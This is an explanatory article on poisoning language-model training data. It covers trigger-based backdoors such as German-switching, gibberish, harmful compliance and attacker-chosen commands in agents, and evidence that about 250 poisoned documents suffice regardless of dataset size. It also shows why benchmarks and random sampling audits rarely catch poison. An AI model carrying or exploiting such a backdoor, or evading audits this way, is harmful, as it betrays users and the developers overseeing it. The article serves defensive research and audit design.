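# Why sampling audits miss poisoned training data, and how far clean retraining repairs a backdoored model

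## Data poisoning, backdoors and how they are measured

Data poisoning is the placing of malicious examples in a model's training data. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, a common purpose of poisoning is to create a backdoor, which is a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. A developer concerned about poisoning needs to know whether anyone can find the malicious examples before training begins and, if not, whether the model can be repaired afterwards. The answers depend a good deal on the stage of training at which the examples enter and on what an experimenter counts as a working backdoor.

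### The stages of training and who supplies the data

Developers train a language model in stages, and the last stage uses far less data than the first. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran every stage to build small agents (models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer), and their figures in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* illustrate the difference.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Hu and colleagues used about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The suppliers at this stage are, in effect, everyone who has put text online. A developer chooses which pages to keep and filters them automatically, but nobody reads them all.

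The later stages, together called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, each a request with a good response. These can come from company staff, outside contractors or public datasets. Hu and colleagues used about 144,000 of them. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same request, in which a human rater or another model has marked one as better, and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. Hu and colleagues used only 9,369 pairs for their agents. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. Hu and colleagues used 200 tasks, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The developer supplies the tasks and a way of checking the results, and the model generates the text it learns from.

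They chose those datasets to suit an experiment, and large companies mostly keep theirs private. Researchers tend to assume that post-training data is safer than pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, describe companies' own post-training sets as heavily curated and often checked by hand, and pretraining sets as too big to verify. The difference in size alone makes the assumption plausible, but it is still an assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, that an attacker might become one, and that researchers have studied this possibility less. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model)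 as a route into post-training.

### A model that switches to German

Souly and colleagues built a harmless backdoor that is one of the clearest published examples. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and resumed its pretraining from a saved checkpoint with some poisoned examples mixed in. Afterwards the model still continued English text in English, unless the text contained a set three-word phrase, after which it continued in German. The phrase is the trigger, and the learned switch of language is the backdoor.

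The choice of German was practical, because a program can recognise the language of a text and nobody has to judge whether the backdoor worked. A sudden change of language is also abnormal at every point in training, so an experimenter can track the backdoor during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after safety training, because before then the model continues harmful text anyway and has no refusals for the trigger to undo. *Gaperon* (2025) also presents a family of English-French models whose developers deliberately planted two language-switching triggers so that others could practise detecting them. The 24-billion-parameter model switches to German on 99.0% of prompts that contain the German trigger.

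Some poisoning has no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favour one product over a rival, or to get a particular fact wrong, whoever asked. Any tester who happens to ask about that product or fact can discover the change. To find a backdoor, the tester must also supply the trigger, which is why ordinary testing does so badly.

Developers mostly judge a model by benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the trigger is very unlikely to be in any of them. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard benchmarks on Pythia with and without the backdoor. The largest difference was one percentage point, on a logic test, and the other seven scores differed by 0.6 points or less. Hu and colleagues also found little difference when they poisoned models from the start of pretraining. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against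 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. The finished agents never showed the backdoored behaviour on ordinary command-line requests. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the basic difficulty of detection is that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

Guessing triggers is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger need not be a phrase. Researchers have also used a text's style, or its mention of events later than the model's training data. A good benchmark score is not evidence for or against a backdoor.

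### What the experiments measure

An experimenter who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, and can therefore measure things that an ordinary tester cannot. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the backdoored behaviour. This rate can mislead on its own. If the backdoor is meant to make a model switch to German, a model that always wrote German would score 100%, even though ordinary use would reveal the problem. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts containing a phrase that resembles the trigger.

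Near-trigger accuracy matters to a defender because it affects how easily a tester can find a backdoor by chance. Suppose a model switches to German after any odd-looking Latin phrase. Its attack success rate and clean accuracy could both be perfect, yet a tester could set off the backdoor without knowing the exact words. When near-trigger accuracy is high, phrases that only resemble the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester is unlikely to find it this way. In the Pythia experiments, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so the new backdoor was a little less precise than its designers would have wanted.

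Papers on poisoning do not all use "clean accuracy" in the same sense. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) traces the term to early work on classifiers, where it meant the share of correct answers on an unpoisoned test set. That is closer to a benchmark score than to the measure Souly and colleagues use, which only requires the model to stay in English. A model that is mediocre at logic puzzles can still have a clean accuracy of 100% by their measure.

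Researchers measure the effects of some backdoors on a scale. One much-studied backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and researchers score the output by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. A perplexity above 100 means, roughly, that the average token had less than a 1% chance of appearing. Zhang and colleagues count any response above 100 as gibberish. Souly and colleagues instead measure how much perplexity rises when they add the trigger, and count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

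One further choice can change a headline figure several times over. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may set off a backdoor on one try and not on the next. Hu and colleagues gave each of about 1,000 prompts 32 tries and reported two numbers: the average success rate of a single try, and the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 tries succeeded. The behaviour in question was running a command of the attacker's choosing. These are the results for their 4-billion-parameter agent at the end of all its training, averaged over three training runs:

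| | Single try | At least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Another trigger | 1.8% | 10.5% |

In the second row, if every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on every try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.018)³², or about 44%, but the observed figure was 10.5%. The successes must therefore cluster. On average, they all came from about a tenth of the prompts, and on those prompts the behaviour appeared in roughly 17% of tries (1.8 divided by 10.5). A defender who knew this trigger and tried it on a handful of prompts could easily pick only from the other nine tenths and see nothing. The training runs also varied widely, from 3.8% to 20.0% on the at-least-once measure, so the average is only a rough estimate for any single model.

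Hu and colleagues prefer the at-least-once figure, 92.7%, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger across many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. That seems right for an action that can compromise a computer. But the German-switching results count single outputs, so the single-try figure, 50.9%, is the right comparison for them.

### How outsiders' text reaches the training data

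Data poisoning would matter little if attackers could not get their text into training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was a partner in the study by Souly and colleagues, points out that anyone can publish text online and that this text may end up in a model's training data. This does not establish whether an attacker could rely on their text being included.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, gave the first strong evidence that an attacker could poison a web-scale training dataset. They examined ten popular datasets and concluded that someone with modest means could poison any of them. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. Both are collections of captioned images, so the price does not carry over directly to the text that language models read, although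 the team found Wikipedia's text vulnerable as well. At the time, they knew of no real attack on such a dataset. They warned the maintainers, and those of six of the ten datasets added checks that let users confirm that a downloaded file matches the one the maintainer originally collected.

Checks like these are useful, but they cannot help when a page already contained the malicious text when it was collected. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether text that outsiders add to other people's ordinary web pages would survive the extraction and filtering that turn a web crawl into a pretraining set. Most of it would not, but the paper estimates that an outsider's text could get through on 0.13% of crawled documents, about twice Wikipedia's share (0.067%) of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining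 dataset.

The 0.13% figure estimates how much of the crawl an attacker could in principle poison, not how much poison the web contains today. The estimate is uncertain because Graf and colleagues simulated the process on saved pages to avoid harming real sites, and some sites will have defences that a saved page does not reveal. They also tested only one filtering system, and the large laboratories may filter more strictly or less. It is safer to conclude only that ordinary filtering, which developers designed to remove low-quality text, does not reliably remove what a stranger has added to a respectable page.

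### Rates and counts

Percentages like these shaped how researchers described attacks. If an attacker's power comes from controlling part of the web, it is natural to measure an attack by its poison rate, the share of training examples or tokens that are poisoned. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1%, or a billion poisoned tokens per trillion, for most of their experiments, and Hu and colleagues kept that default two years later.

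Zhang and colleagues defended the figure by estimating, based on work by Carlini and colleagues, that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. That argument is now dated because it relied on Wikipedia making up 4.3% of the data, whereas all of Wikipedia would make up less than 0.1% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would need to poison much more than Wikipedia to reach that rate today.

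Their experiments also could not show whether the rate was the right thing to measure. They trained every size of model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens, and lowering the rate also lowered the poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. At 0.1%, the largest model in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, which was trained on 260 billion tokens, would need 260 million poisoned ones. Anthropic considers such volumes unrealistic. If attackers had to maintain a fixed rate, the growth of training sets would by itself make poisoning harder.

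Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried, so the number of poisoned documents is a better guide to whether a backdoor takes hold than the poisoning rate, their share of the dataset. The rate still matters for inspecting the data, because it is the probability that a randomly drawn example is poisoned. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, that probability falls as the dataset grows.

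## How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

In a dataset of fixed size, the poison rate rises and falls with the poison count, but when the dataset grows, the rate can fall while the count stays the same. Suppose an attacker places 250 poisoned documents in a collection of one million, a rate of 0.025%. If the developer then expands the collection to 100 million documents, the rate drops to 0.00025%, although all 250 poisoned documents are still there.

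If this dilution does not weaken the backdoor, adding clean text gives a developer no protection. To test whether it does, an experimenter must vary the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. Souly and colleagues were the first to do this for pretraining.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio because it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model received about 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations with three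 different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was the gibberish one, and success meant a rise in perplexity of more than 50. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and with 500 it worked again. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, and the shares of the training data follow from that:

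| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | No |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 100 | 0.0014% | No |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Yes |

The attack in the first row failed even though the poison was about 17 times more concentrated than in the last row, where the attack succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the poisoning rate determines whether an attack succeeds.

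The figure of 250 is approximate, since the team tested nothing between 100 and 250. Judging by Anthropic's published learning curves, the threshold for producing gibberish is probably well below 250 documents for the larger models and nearer to 250 for the smallest. In the runs with 250 documents, the three larger models began to produce gibberish about 45% to 60% of the way through training, after seeing roughly 110 to 150 of the documents. The 600-million-parameter model began only at about 75%, after some 190 documents, and ended with a perplexity rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were almost identical.

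The main comparison changes both model size and the amount of clean data, because the larger models were trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, so if clean data does dilute poison, the two effects could cancel and make the number of poisoned documents needed look constant. The runs on half and double the usual text keep the model the same while varying the amount of clean data fourfold. The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents at each amount of clean data. Fourfold is a modest range, however, and the smaller experiments in the same paper give better evidence on whether clean data dilutes poison.

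### Other behaviours and other stages of training

In the German-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining for 300 steps (a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters) and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained at higher rates learned the backdoor sooner, but success rates were similar across that fiftyfold range when the team compared models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

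The researchers also tested whether earlier training on clean text makes a model harder to poison. They took three saved copies of Pythia, from about a quarter of the way through its original training, about halfway, and almost at the end, and trained each on the same poisoned data at the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the parameters). All three reliably switched to German after four steps on only poisoned examples. The last copy had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this made no visible difference.

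Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, so the team could compare a much wider range of dataset sizes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with varying numbers of poisoned ones. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect on how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. Every run used the same model, so a larger model could not have compensated for the dilution of the poisoned examples. This is the most direct answer to the sceptic's objection, although it concerns fine-tuning, not pretraining.

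The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the German-switching version, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. These estimates are rough. Because of the cost, most points for the largest dataset come from a single training run, and the others from two or three.

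### Why clean data dilutes so little

A likely explanation is that clean data contains nothing that contradicts the backdoor. A rare trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, so the model learns what should follow it only from the poisoned examples. Adding another million clean pages teaches the model nothing about that phrase. However, further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in some of the same team's experiments, so this explanation must be incomplete.

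Poisoning that damages a model in general behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were alike except that one of each pair had some corrupted text in its pretraining data, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

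Both C and the exponent a changed with model size and training length. The team was surprised that the exponent was not a whole number, because they could prove that under smooth conditions the damage should normally grow as the square of the rate.

Here clean and corrupted text train the model toward different outputs on the same ordinary inputs, so it makes sense that their proportions matter. Halder and colleagues did not test any backdoor, and they used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do, so their law does not conflict with the finding that a backdoor needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples. It does mean that "poisoning depends on the count" is too broad, because that finding concerns behaviours tied to a trigger.

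### The fitted trend

"Near-constant" leaves room for some growth, and Souly and colleagues tried to estimate how much. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of simple operations (addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms) for a short formula that fits the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, with n for the size of the dataset and k for the poison count, the result was:

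attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

The inner exponent, 0.9^k, shrinks towards zero as k rises, and any number raised to a power near zero is close to 1. Enough poisoned examples therefore bring the success rate close to 100% whatever the value of n. Solving for k gives the count needed to reach a chosen success rate s:

k = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ) / ln(1/0.9)

The paper describes the required count as growing roughly as log log n, because the dataset size n appears in the formula only inside a logarithm of a logarithm. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives 32 poisoned examples at n = 1,000, 35 at 10,000 and 37 at 100,000. The formula for Llama has the same general form, but the one for Pythia's pretraining does not contain n.

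These formulas are not reliable enough to predict a count. The values of 32 to 37 are well below the 50 to 90 found in the experiments. Rounding could explain the gap, since the same formula gives 54, 59 and 63 with 0.94 in place of 0.9. But a formula this sensitive to its second decimal place describes little more than the shape of a curve. The paper cautions that many different functions look alike over the range studied, and that adding or dropping a few data points, or allowing the program different operations, can produce a different equation. The fits therefore don't justify trusting the formulas' answers when n is a trillion.

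### The count varies between experiments

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends little on dataset size but can depend heavily on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues changed only the learning rate in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, the number needed for 80% success ranged between 20 and 90, a bigger change than they saw from a hundredfold increase in the dataset. The developer chooses the learning rate, usually for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and an outsider would not normally know it.

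How the poisoned examples are spread across training also matters. A model learns from a batch of examples at each step, and the Pythia models needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them fell in the same batch. In the test with three saved copies, where the batches contained only poisoned examples, four steps amounted to about 4,100 of them. The paper's tentative explanation is that a model needs a certain number of separate steps that include some poison, so extra poisoned examples within one step are partly wasted. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples may be a proxy for the number of steps that include them, though poison scattered through a web crawl would rarely be this concentrated.

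Independent teams have since found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but the numbers they report are quite different. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, using a different backdoor that also undid refusals. Its success rate rose sharply and levelled off at around 50 poisoned examples, largely regardless of dataset or model size. This is close to the GPT-3.5-turbo figure, although the tasks differed.

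Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, needed far more poisoned examples. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor made an agent take an extra action the user had not requested, and the team counted it as installed if this happened in at least 90% of tests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even with the smallest clean set, where 750 would be 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

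That result is strong evidence against the poison rate as the deciding factor, because even a rate of nearly half was not enough when there were too few poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues also found no steady trend when they grouped their runs by poison rate. Their evidence that clean data doesn't protect the model is weaker, because they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

The threshold was not always sharp in their runs. At one combination of clean and poisoned data, four training runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training loss, the error developers monitor during training, was almost identical, so it could not be used to tell which run had acquired the backdoor. A developer who trained one model without harm could not conclude that the same data would be harmless in another run.

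Even on the same task, the same number of poisoned examples can work in one set-up and fail in another. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples in a tweet-sentiment dataset gave a success rate of at least 99% in some set-ups, while in others the rate stayed below 8% even with 200. On a set of exam-style questions, 200 poisoned examples gave 56% in one set-up and more than 92% in two others. All these runs used the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the differences came from the design of the attack and the data around it.

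In the fine-tuning studies, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to about 1,000. No single number holds for all backdoors, but for a given backdoor and training method, the number stays roughly constant as the dataset grows.

### Harder behaviours

Most of these behaviours are easy to learn. Writing gibberish or switching to German after a fixed phrase requires no judgement about when or how to act. Anthropic describes the behaviours in the pretraining study as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex ones, such as writing insecure code. Earlier researchers had found complex behaviours harder to implant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but does not show that 250 documents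 could install a complex policy for stealing data in a leading model.

The available comparisons suggest that more complex backdoors need more poisoned examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that training a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples. A more complex covert behaviour took about 60,000 under the same set-up, many of them meant to teach the model when not to show it. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiments, 250 poisoned pretraining documents left no measurable backdoor in the finished agents, and 2,500 left one that appeared on only 1.4% of prompts.

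Neither comparison shows how the number of examples needed changes with a backdoor's complexity. Hu and colleagues looked for a command issued in an agent's chat format. Their models learned that format only in supervised fine-tuning, so they could not test for the command straight after pretraining, whereas Souly and colleagues could measure gibberish at that point. With 250 poisoned documents, the agents showed no backdoor after any stage of post-training, but it is unclear whether the models never learned it or fine-tuning removed it. Souly and colleagues say it is an open question whether more complex backdoors need more data.

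It is also possible that complex behaviours need more poisoned examples, but that the number needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues point that way. Backdooring their agent took perhaps ten times as many examples as the simpler fine-tuning backdoors, but the number of poisoned examples still predicted success better than their share of the dataset did. If that holds more widely, a larger dataset would protect against a complicated backdoor no better than against a simple one.

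### Larger models and contrary results

The largest model in the pretraining study had 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. The study's training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Going from 260 billion to 10 trillion, for example, would be a 38-fold increase, almost as large as that entire range. The tested models also had between 10 and 40 training tokens per parameter, and developers who want a small model that is cheap to run often go far beyond that. The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs stayed flat over the range tested and may stay flat beyond it, but nobody has published the experiment.

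The claim has sometimes been worded more broadly than this evidence supports. In a short summary on their Oxford research group's website, two of the researchers behind Souly et al. wrote that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The paper's abstract is more careful and gives the range of models. Its discussion, however, concludes that attacks become easier as models scale up, because a larger dataset offers more places to insert malicious text while the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes. That conclusion follows within the tested range, but beyond it depends on the number staying nearly constant.

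Earlier evidence on model size was mixed. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) found larger models harder to poison. On one dataset of emotional text, poison had to make up at least 5% of the data for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and at least 10% for a 30-billion-parameter one, to match the results from a 7-billion-parameter model. Since the dataset was the same, the number of poisoned examples must have risen too. A later study by Bowen and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues cite in support of their own result, found larger models more susceptible. The 2023 result is weak evidence against 72 pretraining runs, because it comes from one fine-tuning dataset and a more complicated backdoor, with several triggers in different parts of the prompt. But it is a reason not to assume that greater model size always helps the attacker or leaves the number of poisoned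 examples needed unchanged.

The closest thing to evidence that the poisoning rate matters comes from *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which describes backdoors in two models trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Neither model showed any sign of the backdoor until poison made up about 0.35% of the data it had seen, and the successful backdoors were close to fully effective by 1%. The paper reports that the 1% limit held even though the two training sets differed in size, as one would expect if the rate mattered.

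However, the models also differed in size, architecture and how they divide a sequence into tokens, and any of these could have offset a difference in the count. The experimenters also raised the dose on a fixed schedule within each run, so the count and the rate rose together. A proper test would train one DNA model on two datasets of different sizes with the same number of poisoned sequences in each.

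The evidence supports assuming that adding clean data will not noticeably raise the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, at least for a simple triggered behaviour in a model of up to 13 billion parameters pretrained on up to 260 billion tokens. "Near-constant" describes results in that range and in fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Developers can sensibly assume the same for larger models, because otherwise they would be relying on a dilution effect that the experiments tested for and barely found.

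The figure of 250 is less reliable than the flat trend. Fewer poisoned examples can still do harm, and the number needed varies between attacks. Anyone planning to inspect fine-tuning data should allow for as few as 20 to 50 harmful examples, while implanting a complicated behaviour through pretraining data might take thousands.

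## The chance that a random sample contains a poisoned example

A developer who cannot read a whole training set can run a sampling audit, which means inspecting a random part of the dataset to judge the whole. Inspectors of other large inventories work this way, and statisticians call one common version discovery sampling. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* explains that the auditor expects to find nothing wrong, and that a single defective item often triggers some action. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from the US government laboratory PNNL, applies the method to surfaces that may be contaminated. The inspector divides the surface into equal cells and calculates the chance that a random sample of cells includes at least one bad one.

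An audit of a random sample of training data can find poisoning only if the sample includes at least one poisoned document. The chance of this is an upper limit on the audit's chance of finding the poisoning, since a reader may see a poisoned document and not recognise it.

### Deriving the chance

Suppose a dataset holds N documents, K of them poisoned, and an auditor reads n different documents chosen at random. The number of possible samples is C(N, n), where C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of these samples, C(N − K, n) contain only clean documents. All samples are equally likely, so:

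chance of at least one poisoned document = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

*On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) uses the same formula to check elections in which an adversary has tampered with some precincts, which take the place of documents.

The formula is awkward to compute by hand, but there is a simple approximation. Any one poisoned document has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. The audit misses the poison only if all K documents escape. Treating the escapes as independent gives:

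chance of at least one poisoned document ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

Missing one poisoned document is not quite independent of missing another. When the sample misses one, all n places go to the remaining documents, so each of the other poisoned documents is slightly more likely to be included. The approximation therefore slightly underestimates the chance that the sample contains a poisoned document, but with 250 poisoned documents among millions the error is negligible.

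If an auditor samples n of N documents, K of which are poisoned, and n is a small part of N, the chance of missing every poisoned document is close to e^(−nK/N). Here nK/N is the average number of poisoned documents in such a sample. If it equals 3, the chance of a miss is e^(−3), or just under 5%. By this "rule of three", an auditor who reads enough documents to expect three poisoned ones will see at least one about 95% of the time.

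The rule also works in reverse, giving an upper limit on the risk of an event that has not yet been seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained this to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, its true risk could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can rule out a risk above 1%, but not a risk of 0.5%.

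### A sample of 3,000 documents

An auditor must decide in advance the lowest rate of poisoning that the sample should be able to detect. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the International Plant Protection Convention's standard for inspecting shipments for plant pests, calls the equivalent rate for infestation the level of detection and lists the sample size needed for each level. To detect an infestation of 0.1% with 95% confidence, an inspector needs 950 units from a shipment of 1,000, 2,588 from one of 10,000 and 2,950 from one of 100,000. For larger shipments, the number levels off at about 3,000.

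A fixed-size sample works equally well for datasets of any size only if the share of poisoned documents stays the same. Three thousand documents would be enough to catch the 0.1% poison rate that Zhang and colleagues used in most of their experiments, however large the dataset. Rivest compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed white sand. If the share of black grains is the same, one handful does equally well for a cupful, a bucketful or a beach. But if an attacker needs only 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size, the poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows, and a fixed-size sample becomes less likely to include a poisoned document.

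Among the models that Souly and colleagues trained on the standard amount of text for their size, the smallest used about 12 billion tokens and the largest about 260 billion. Assuming that a document averages 1,000 tokens, the two datasets hold 12 million and 260 million documents. If each dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 3,000 documents has a 6.1% chance of including at least one of them in the smaller dataset and a 0.29% chance in the larger.

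A developer would learn very little from a clean result. By the rule of three, if all 3,000 sampled documents are clean, the developer can be 95% confident that the poison rate is below 0.1%. The larger dataset could still contain up to 260,000 poisoned documents, about a thousand times as many as the attack needed.

The assumed document length, if anything, overstates the chance that a sample contains a poisoned example. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose training data held about 20.1 billion tokens in 33.7 million documents, or roughly 600 tokens per document. At that length, the two datasets would hold 20 million and 433 million documents, and the chances would fall to 3.7% and 0.17%.

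In their work on covert loyalties, Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random transcripts from each of several fine-tuning datasets and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate them for concern. Poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the three diluted datasets, and in each case at least one of the transcripts rated most concerning was poisoned. A sample of 100 was enough because, by the rule of three, it is likely to include a poisoned transcript when the poison rate is about 3% or more. At 3.125%, the chance is 96%.

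The researchers kept the amount of poison the models saw roughly constant and diluted it with harmless conversations, so the dataset doubled each time the poison rate halved. After two more doublings, the same audit would have had a 54% chance of including any poison. If 250 of 12 million documents were poisoned, the chance would be 0.2%. The experiment is encouraging for datasets where poison makes up several per cent, but provides little evidence about rates of one or twenty per million.

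### Samples that grow with the dataset

If an auditor samples a fixed fraction of the dataset, adding clean data barely changes the chance of including a poisoned example. That chance depends approximately on only the fraction sampled, n/N, and the number of poisoned examples, K. A 1% random sample has a chance of 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%, of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, whether the dataset holds 12 million documents or 12 billion.

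Reaching 95% takes slightly more. Solving the formula for the fraction gives 1 − 0.05^(1/250), or 1.19% of the data.

| | 12 million documents | 260 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with 3,000 documents | 6.1% | 0.29% |
| Chance with a 1% sample | 92% | 92% |
| Documents in a 1% sample | 120,000 | 2.6 million |
| Documents needed for a 95% chance | 143,000 | 3.1 million |

The main obstacle is the time needed to read the documents. At three minutes each, 3,000 documents would take one person about four weeks. The 143,000 documents in the smaller case would take between three and four working years, and the 3.1 million in the larger case about 77. Assuming shorter documents would not help much, because there would be more of them and the auditor would still have to read about 3.1 billion tokens in the larger case.

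A fraction that suits one attack can also be wrong for another. Rivest criticises rules such as "check 1%", which California had adopted for its elections. By the rule of three, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including a bad item only if there are at least 300 of them. With 250 the chance is only slightly lower, but with 50 it drops to 39%. The auditor doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, so has to guess the number when choosing the fraction.

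When the number of bad items stays constant as the total grows, sampling a fixed fraction gives consistent results, unlike sampling a fixed number. The IPPC standard warns that fixed fractions give inconsistent results, but its example assumes that 10% of the units are infested, so larger shipments contain more infested units. A 2% sample therefore has a 19% chance of catching the infestation in a shipment of 100 and a 99.8% chance in a shipment of 3,000.

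The standard does allow for this case. It suggests that inspectors who care about the number of infested units set a limit per shipment instead of a percentage, because a 1% infestation means ten units in a shipment of 1,000 and a hundred in a shipment of 10,000. *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) gives the sample size that follows from such a limit. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of D contaminated items among N, an inspector should draw about 3N/D items, so for a fixed D the sample must grow in proportion to the shipment. If D is 250, the sample is about 1.2% of all the items.

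Sampling cannot prove that a dataset is free of poisoned documents. Rivest notes that an auditor who wants to know whether any fraud has occurred would, in the worst case, have to check every item.

### Dividing a sample among sources

A training set usually combines several sources, and an auditor can sample each one separately. *Manacá-1B*'s data, for example, was 73% general web text, 24% legal and legislative documents and 3% Wikipedia, measured in tokens. The simplest plan is to draw from each source in proportion to its size, which is called proportional allocation.

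Lane and colleagues prove that proportional allocation gives at least the intended chance of detection wherever the contamination lies. Suppose source k makes up a share w_k of the dataset and has a poison rate p_k. It receives w_k n of the n draws, and the chance that all of them are clean is about (1 − p_k)^(w_k n). The chance of missing the poison is the product of these terms over all the sources, and its logarithm is n times the average of log(1 − p_k), weighted by w_k.

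Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the average of several numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average. The chance of a miss is therefore highest when every source has the same poison rate, and it then equals the chance for an ordinary random sample. Any difference in poison rates between sources makes a miss less likely.

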